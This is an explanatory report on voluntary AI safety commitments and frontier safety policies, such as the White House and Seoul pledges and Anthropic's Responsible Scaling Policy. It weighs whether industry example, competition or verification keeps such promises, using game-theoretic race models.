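# What Makes Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Hold or Fail: Competition, Investors and Verification

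## What AI companies have promised and what holds them to it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required a company to make. The promises that matter most here come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, hold a model back or stop building it. These abilities would include helping someone make a biological weapon and carrying out large cyberattacks with little human help.

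AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and to the governments that hosted a summit in Seoul. They have also made commitments in their own policies.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, for a total of sixteen. The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate agreement.

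Four of the commitments concern the safety and security of the models. The companies promised to attack their own systems before release to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and to have independent experts do some of the testing. They promised to share what they learn about risks with each other, governments and researchers. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. The other four commitments concern public trust. The companies promised watermarks or similar tools that show when AI made a piece of content, public reports on what each system can and cannot do, research on social harms such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

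The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September text applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The change mattered for companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never have trained a model that the July wording covered.

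The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. They carry no penalties, and Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies' public record against the commitments, note that the government set up no way to monitor compliance.

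### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen. Four more companies joined later.

| Commitments | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
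| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | All seven July 2023 signatories above, plus Cohere, IBM, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI |
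| Seoul | Joined later | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Unlike the White House list, which is mostly about good practice, the Seoul text sets out limits. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them, to monitor how close its models come to those thresholds, and to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In extreme cases, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining these measures by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

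The signatories kept considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach as the science develops if it tells the public and gives its reasons. It may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign at the Seoul summit. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a parallel set of commitments in China. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds much of the language similar and some of it identical. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what a company does when a model reaches one.

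### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy explains how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

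At least thirteen companies have published a frontier AI safety policy. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. DeepSeek then published a risk management policy around the start of December 2026, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*.

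Most of the policies have a similar structure. The company identifies a few ways AI could lead to catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each, it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will add protections. It explains when and how it will test for that ability, how it will secure the model's weights and prevent misuse of the released product, and who is responsible for ensuring this is done. Many companies also state conditions under which they would halt a release or all development.

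METR found that all twelve policies include safeguards for released models, nine include capability thresholds, and only eight include conditions for halting development. The four policies without such conditions belong to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all agreed in Seoul that in extreme cases they would not develop a model at all.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these policies centre on if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. METR quotes a clear example from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

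The "if" is a capability that OpenAI labels High. A model has it when it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same person could have done using the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify.

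A company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. Biologists can write questions about the hard steps in making a pathogen and compare the model's answers with those of experts. Researchers can also run an uplift trial, in which they give novices access to the model and assess how much it helps them. Anthropic did both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The answer is seldom a clear yes or no. For example, OpenAI judged that its deep research tool, before any safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

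Under the "then" part of the commitment, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and suitable security during development. That wording is general, but Anthropic (2023) gives a more detailed example on its Responsible Scaling Policy page, where in October 2024 it described plans for classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and the system's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would catch what the classifiers missed, and staff would respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Customers with a legitimate need for looser settings, such as safety testers, would be vetted first.

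If a model reaches the High threshold and its safeguards are not ready, OpenAI does not release it but may continue developing it. A model would reach a further threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. At that threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

Keeping the commitment becomes expensive at this point, because the company may have to hold back a finished model it has already paid for while its rivals sell theirs. The company also set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and will decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

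### What can hold a company to its word

Some of these promises are becoming legal requirements. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own practices and government bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The checking is still limited. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

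SB 53 also does not cover everything companies have promised. Anthropic, for example, still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, now at version 3.4, as voluntary, and publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Pressure to keep promises the law does not cover has to come from elsewhere.

Reputation is the most obvious source of pressure to keep a commitment. If journalists or researchers expose a breach, the company loses trust among the public and the officials who might regulate it. Staff can object, report a breach or resign, which matters to a company competing for scarce researchers. Customers, especially large businesses and governments, can write safety terms into their contracts or buy from someone else. A board can block a release or dismiss the chief executive. Investors can make their money conditional on a commitment, but they can also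 push for a release that the commitment is delaying. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission can use consumer-protection law against a company that deceives its customers, and a false public claim about safety testing might qualify.

Some companies have strengthened these checks on themselves. Anthropic has a channel for employees to report breaches of its policy, with a rule against retaliation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can also request outside review of the company's risk reports. But all of these pressures depend on somebody noticing a broken promise, and some broken promises are much easier to notice than others.

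### Three ways a promise can fail

A company may break its promise. This is easy to check for the Seoul commitments, because they set a date for publishing a framework. Ten months after that date, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. (IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but whether either counts is debatable.) Earlier, at the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

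A company may instead rewrite the promise so that conduct that would have breached it no longer does. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. The lapse was minor. Companies also have good reasons to revise their policies as the science improves, and the Seoul text expressly allows them to. But a reader who checks only the current version will find no breach, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions often leave changes out.

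The promise may also be too vague to break. When Wang and colleagues set out to score companies on the White House commitments, they found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to write thirty yes-or-no indicators themselves. It is hard to say what would violate a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example. xAI has published a framework of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

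More precise wording does not fully solve the problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the leading developers' cyberattack thresholds and found that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much additional harm it expects to result. Companies also often rely on their own private tests, which leaves outsiders little to check.

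A company's perfect record of keeping its commitments is therefore weak evidence that they work, because it can achieve one by promising very little or only what it would have done anyway. In this report, a commitment is tractable if it can be made to change what a company does in ways that hurt its business, such as delaying a release or turning down a sale.

Researchers disagree about how often AI companies can keep these promises, and why. Some think a safety-minded company can raise standards across the industry by showing that a stricter policy is workable, until rivals feel they have to match it. Others expect competition and investors' demands to weaken the promises as soon as keeping them means falling behind. A third group thinks promises last only where someone outside the company can check them and penalize the company for breaking them.

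## The case that safety-minded companies can raise the standard for all

Anthropic's leaders call this view the race to the top. In a late-2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, chief executive Dario Amodei described it as an attempt to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". The argument depends on companies coming to compete on safety, as they already do on speed and price, so that even those without Anthropic's motives have a selfish reason to match whichever company is doing best.

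Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly to raise standards at other companies. In February 2026, it said it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. It had also hoped to use its capability thresholds to warn others. If a model became able to help someone make a bioweapon from start to finish, Anthropic would add safeguards itself, then take its evidence to rivals and governments and urge them to act too.

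### How an example could spread

The process starts when a company at the frontier shows that a safeguard is affordable. A company with a weak model cannot show this, because the model needs little protection and few customers would miss it. Until somebody runs a safeguard on a leading product, rivals can say that it would ruin the business. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic could stop its models from helping with a narrow range of weapons tasks "without compromising their commercial viability". That May the company switched on ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that includes its classifiers. It later reported that the cost had been reasonable.

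Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies and later led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's. He has said that much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. Karnofsky thinks these teams would have put other things first if the company had not publicly set the goal.

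Next, rivals copy the safeguard, perhaps without caring much about safety. Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, research that tries to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic funded it for years with no commercial return, but it attracted recruits. Amodei says he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. He says some rivals were inspired by the research, while others worried about looking less responsible. Amodei accepts that Anthropic loses its hiring advantage when rivals follow its example.

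Customers can push in the same direction. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic's app surged to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This gives the view some indirect support. People who download an app after reading a headline are rewarding a public stand, and most of them will never come across a bioweapon classifier or know whether one works.

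Officials and courts may matter more. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written at the Paris summit of February 2025, Peter Wildeford points out that a company that backs out of a public promise risks both outrage and regulation. He also describes a less obvious pressure from negligence law. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once several developers screen requests for help with bioweapons, a developer that does not will find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even if it never promised anything.

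Finally, lawmakers require the practice. Wildeford compares this to aviation, where airlines agreed on safety practices through their industry associations and regulators later built on them. Karnofsky argues that officials are much more willing to require something companies already do, because they care a great deal about whether a rule will slow the AI industry down. This has already happened with safety frameworks, which California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish. Anthropic counts those laws among its policy's successes.

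Neither Karnofsky nor Wildeford thinks setting an example is enough. Wildeford calls voluntary commitments a beginning and expects competition to weaken them if law does not follow. Karnofsky used to picture companies competing over the wording of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do something good and the rest to match whatever parts of it outsiders can see. Anthropic has written a little of this matching into its own policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promises a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable.

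### How far safety policies have spread

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. When METR first compared the policies, in August 2024, those three were the only detailed ones. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published theirs around the Paris summit, the deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted.

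OpenAI followed Anthropic's policy with its own after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, but Meta took seventeen, as the essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out. Amodei therefore overstated the speed when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. The essay accepts that competition can produce safer products, but argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company becomes safe enough, and that a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

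METR's comparison also gives some idea of what the later companies copied. It checks the nine newer policies for nine elements that the first three policies shared. The table shows the results as of METR's December 2025 edition, leaving out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they have every element.

| Element of the policy | Later policies that include it (of nine) | Companies without it |
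|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 9 | None |
| Internal or outside oversight | 9 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights | 8 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 6 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
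| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The policies of Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements, and Cohere's contains four. Every company described some safeguards and some oversight, and said how it would revise its policy. Fewer agreed to conditions that could stop a product. The least common element is a promise to test thoroughly. A cursory test can miss a dangerous ability, and then the company won't know that the model has reached the threshold for triggering the safeguards.

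The policies also differ in the dangers they address. Nearly all cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six of the twelve cover the automation of AI research. Cohere's policy is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Anthropic's was about catastrophes, so Cohere is a weak example of a company that followed Anthropic's lead.

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese commitments of December 2024, because some of the wording matches closely. Both sets of signatories promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build internal safety organisations. The Chinese text lacks Seoul's focus on red lines. Singer suggests this focus might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to signal that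 it would not overregulate.

A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese text, and a ministry-guided industry alliance led the effort, so the text also did not spread by one company watching another. Singer notes that earlier recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That resembles Wildeford's path from industry practice to law, except that the state was involved from the start.

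### The case of the bioweapon classifier

The spread of a working safeguard would be stronger evidence than the spread of a written policy. The best candidate is the classifier that screens conversations for help with biological weapons. Anthropic described its plans for one in October 2024 and deployed it with its other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In February 2026 it wrote that "some companies" had since introduced similar classifiers.

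Anthropic does not name these companies or say when they acted, so the only dates available are for its own actions. Even with the other dates, it would be hard to tell whether the companies copied Anthropic or solved the same problem independently. OpenAI's High threshold for biological threats already required safeguards before release, and screening conversations is a fairly obvious way to provide them. Anthropic's work may still have made the decision easier for others by showing that a popular product could run with such a filter. Amodei's story about interpretability, unlike this one, explains how the practice spread, through job candidates, but he names no company and gives no date, and he runs the company that gets the credit.

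### Whether the example did the work

The timing of the policies fits other explanations at least as well as it fits the race to the top. The most important is that governments asked companies for such policies. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing one before the Seoul summit. The other nine policies in METR's comparison came after the Seoul commitments had set a deadline for publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline.

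Law is a second explanation for why the companies' policies are similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, makes the general point that shared regulatory pressure could have produced similar policies whether or not anyone was following Anthropic. The companies also all drew on METR's original proposal, which may explain some of the resemblance between Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's.

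Anthropic's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that influencing governments was always one of the ways its example was supposed to work. If officials in London and Seoul asked for safety frameworks because they had seen that Anthropic and OpenAI could write them, Anthropic deserves some credit for the nine later policies too. That is plausible, but the claim becomes more modest, namely that the example supplied a template and a government request got most companies to use it. Even with both, six Seoul signatories still had no framework.

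Better evidence would be a costly safeguard that appeared at one company and then at a rival, when no law required it and no summit commitment called for it. Accounts from inside the rival would help even more, such as former staff describing how they won an argument with management by pointing to what Anthropic had done. Companies that had signed no commitments and were not covered by the new laws would make a useful comparison group, since any policy they published could not be a response to those commitments or laws.

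Anthropic's decision to loosen its own policy in February 2026 offers another test of whether rivals follow its example. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, worried that other companies would weaken their policies in response, because many had modelled them on Anthropic's. If rivals did so while the law stayed the same, this would suggest that they had been following Anthropic all along. It would be awkward evidence for the race to the top, since a company whose example can raise standards can also lower them. It would not be conclusive, because the competition that led Anthropic to loosen its policy also affects its rivals.

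### Whether taking part speeds up the race

A safety-minded company has to be at the frontier for its example to influence others, and staying there means building ever more capable models. Critics think this does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the example, because every strong new competitor gives the others a reason to move faster. Dubach describes Anthropic, five years into its mission of raising rivals' safety standards, as "one of the most aggressive frontier scalers".

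Gan (2026) models the economics of this worry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every company's stake. Each company counts only its own share of that loss. As more companies join, that share shrinks, and each company demands a larger reduction in danger before it will accept a month's delay. This result assumes that extra companies do not change the industry's total danger at a given level of research. If each new company instead adds its own full amount of danger, companies may devote less of their computing power to the race, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

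In this model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint interests. If only one company slows to the cooperative pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and most of the benefit of cooperating is lost.

Gan also modeled something close to the best outcome a race to the top could produce, in which every company raises the share of its computing power spent on safety research from the model's usual 5 percent to 25 percent but keeps racing. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, while slowing down together cuts it to about 4 percent. If these estimates are even roughly right, companies that copy each other's safeguards without also slowing down are missing most of the available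 safety.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The weak effect of extra safety research also follows from an assumption. In the model, half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half has steeply diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety budget makes learning only one and a half times as fast. Someone who expects a good safeguard to be worth far more than that has no reason to accept the result.

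*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that the state of a race affects how carefully people behave. It had people choose between safe and unsafe development, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. The main finding was that falling behind drove unsafe development. A strong new entrant pushes another competitor further back, so the finding counts against joining the race. It also counts against a safety-minded company staying in the race but letting itself drop behind. However, people playing a game are a rough guide to companies with boards and lawyers.

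Anthropic replies that the race would go on without it. If it slowed down or left, it argues, less responsible developers would set the pace, and it would lose, in its policy's words, its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Amodei's own example of restraint gives this some support. He says Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, and the race started anyway. Anthropic lost an early lead by waiting, and Amodei does not claim that the delay persuaded anyone else to wait.

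Speaking to Axios about AI companies, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said it is "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. On this view, a company did not have to choose between racing and leaving the field to someone worse, since it could also have campaigned for rules that bound everybody.

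The disagreement depends on a few facts that nobody has established. One is what would happen to Anthropic's researchers, chips and customers if it left. If they mostly went to OpenAI, Google and xAI, AI development would continue at about the same pace, and the industry would lose a source of good examples. If Anthropic's products have made those companies release models sooner, its presence has left less time for safety research. Another is whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would replace it, including when care is expensive. Gan's model cannot settle this because its three companies are interchangeable.

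The safeguards that have spread by example so far have been the cheaper ones, and the worst risks may need much more. Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that the strongest protections in its earlier policy might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

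## The case that competition undoes voluntary promises

In their July 2024 essay *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then ten months old, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the economics of the industry leave a company little choice, however sincere its founders are.

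The argument starts with the cost of training. A safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier to study the most capable models and attract the researchers it needs. Staying there takes enormous computing power, which only the big technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for. These funders can take their money elsewhere. Suppose Microsoft had serious reason to believe that a developer might refuse, on moral grounds, to release a model that had cost Microsoft billions. Microsoft would do better to back a less scrupulous developer or build the model itself. Hermle and Leicht suggest that funding the first developer anyway might even breach Microsoft's duty to its shareholders.

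A developer therefore has to convince its funders that it is pursuing profit as hard as it can. If it fails, it loses its computing power and falls behind, and a company that does put profit first takes its place. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The founders may have meant every word of their safety policy, but once it starts to cost serious money they must choose between the policy and their funding, and nobody outside the company can make them choose the policy. Hermle and Leicht did not expect public anger to change this. They pointed to Meta, which had no safety policy at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it. (Meta had in fact already agreed in Seoul to publish one, and later did so.)

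Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic proved the prediction right when it loosened its policy in February 2026. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his remark suggests that competition can also undo a promise less visibly, when a company keeps the wording but interprets its own test results generously.

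The claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier is too strong. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it capped their returns, and into Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Hermle and Leicht also concede that a lot of safety work improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. Their conclusion would still follow from the weaker claim that funders lose patience when a promise blocks a valuable release. How often that happens is an empirical question. Even a company with endlessly patient investors would have rivals, and researchers have built formal models of how competition alone can affect whether a company keeps its promises.

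### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

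Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has high enmity, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

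Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It has two options:

- It can win with a safety level just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e).

The rival will cut its precautions and win whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without provoking this. It therefore settles at

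s = Δ/e, or at s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. With enmity at 1, its safety level is 0.2, so the race has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.3, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The rival would prefer that chance of success, just under 10 percent, to the leader's victory, which it values at zero.

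When enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4. The rival could still win by setting its own level just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. But letting the leader win now gives the rival 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 as well, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win.

How careful the leading team is depends on the size of its lead, not on how capable it is, so two highly capable teams that are nearly tied will take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think real teams could reach that point gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the other.

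### What happens when the leader makes a promise

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that binds itself in advance, but their scoring rule and payoffs are enough to calculate what would happen to one. If the leader has the same lead of 0.2, enmity is again 1, and the leader irrevocably promises a safety level of 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning this way is worth about 0.6 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth nothing, so the rival chooses that level and wins. The promise still lowers the chance of disaster from 80 percent to about 40 percent.

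This only works if the promise is irrevocable. The leader gets a payoff of 0.2 if it drops the promise and 0 if it keeps it. If it can rewrite the promise at will, the rival will expect it to, and the race will end at 0.2, just as it would without a promise. With one rival and enmity 1, a lone promise is therefore either one the leader would have kept anyway or one that makes it lose the race. This is close to Hermle and Leicht's conclusion, and it does not depend on investors.

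A leader that cares more about safety than about winning may still want to make the promise. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is only 0.1. Without a promise, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 and gets a payoff of 0.2. If it promises complete safety, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader values that outcome at about 0.45, so it is better off making the promise and losing.

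This reasoning fails if a third team is close behind the second. Suppose enmity is again 1 and the lead is again 0.2, with the third team 0.05 behind the second. If the leader promises a safety level of 0.8, it effectively drops out, and the other two race each other. The second team wins with a safety level of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95 percent. Anthropic similarly argues that if it slowed down, less responsible developers would set the pace.

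Finally, suppose an agreement binds both original teams to a safety level of at least 0.8. The leader can be 0.2 more careful than its rival and still tie, so it can win with a safety level just under 1.

| Situation (leader 0.2 ahead, enmity 1) | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a promise | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader alone promises 0.8 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
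| The leader alone promises 0.8, and a third team is 0.05 behind the rival | Rival | 0.05 | 95% |
| An agreement binds both teams to at least 0.8 | Leader | Just under 1 | Near 0 |

The first row is the paper's own result, and the others are calculations from its rules. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, but a team with enmity 1 gains nothing by signing one if it expects to lose under it. With enmity 0.5, signing would raise the rival's payoff from 0.2 to about 0.5, giving it a good reason to sign. Reducing enmity therefore makes the race safer and an agreement easier to reach. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could do this by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

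### How the number of teams and their information change the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum makes skill more important than cutting corners, which lowers the risk. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

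| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every row, mainly because the gap between the top two teams is usually smaller in a crowded race. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

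Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether a rival is close enough behind to give them a reason to cut precautions. The danger is usually greatest when teams know everyone's capability, although this can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about what their AI systems can do. But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. When companies can watch each other and react, openness can have the opposite effect.

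### When rivals can trust each other to slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which two companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a lower rate β.

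The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. If both race rather than pace themselves, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress offsets part of the gain from its own. If a company takes its rival's speed as given, racing raises its profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. Whether restraint can last depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster, compares with these two numbers.

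With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is below 0.5, the two companies are jointly better off racing, and no agreement to pace can last. When it is above 1, a leader could gain by pausing for a while, even against a rival that always races, so racing forever is a mistake. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can be stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

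Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a danger of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead. The leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace alongside it, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 from slowing down for a while and 0.3448 from racing at once (in units of its initial profits). That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. Companies in the same danger could therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on how the rival will respond.

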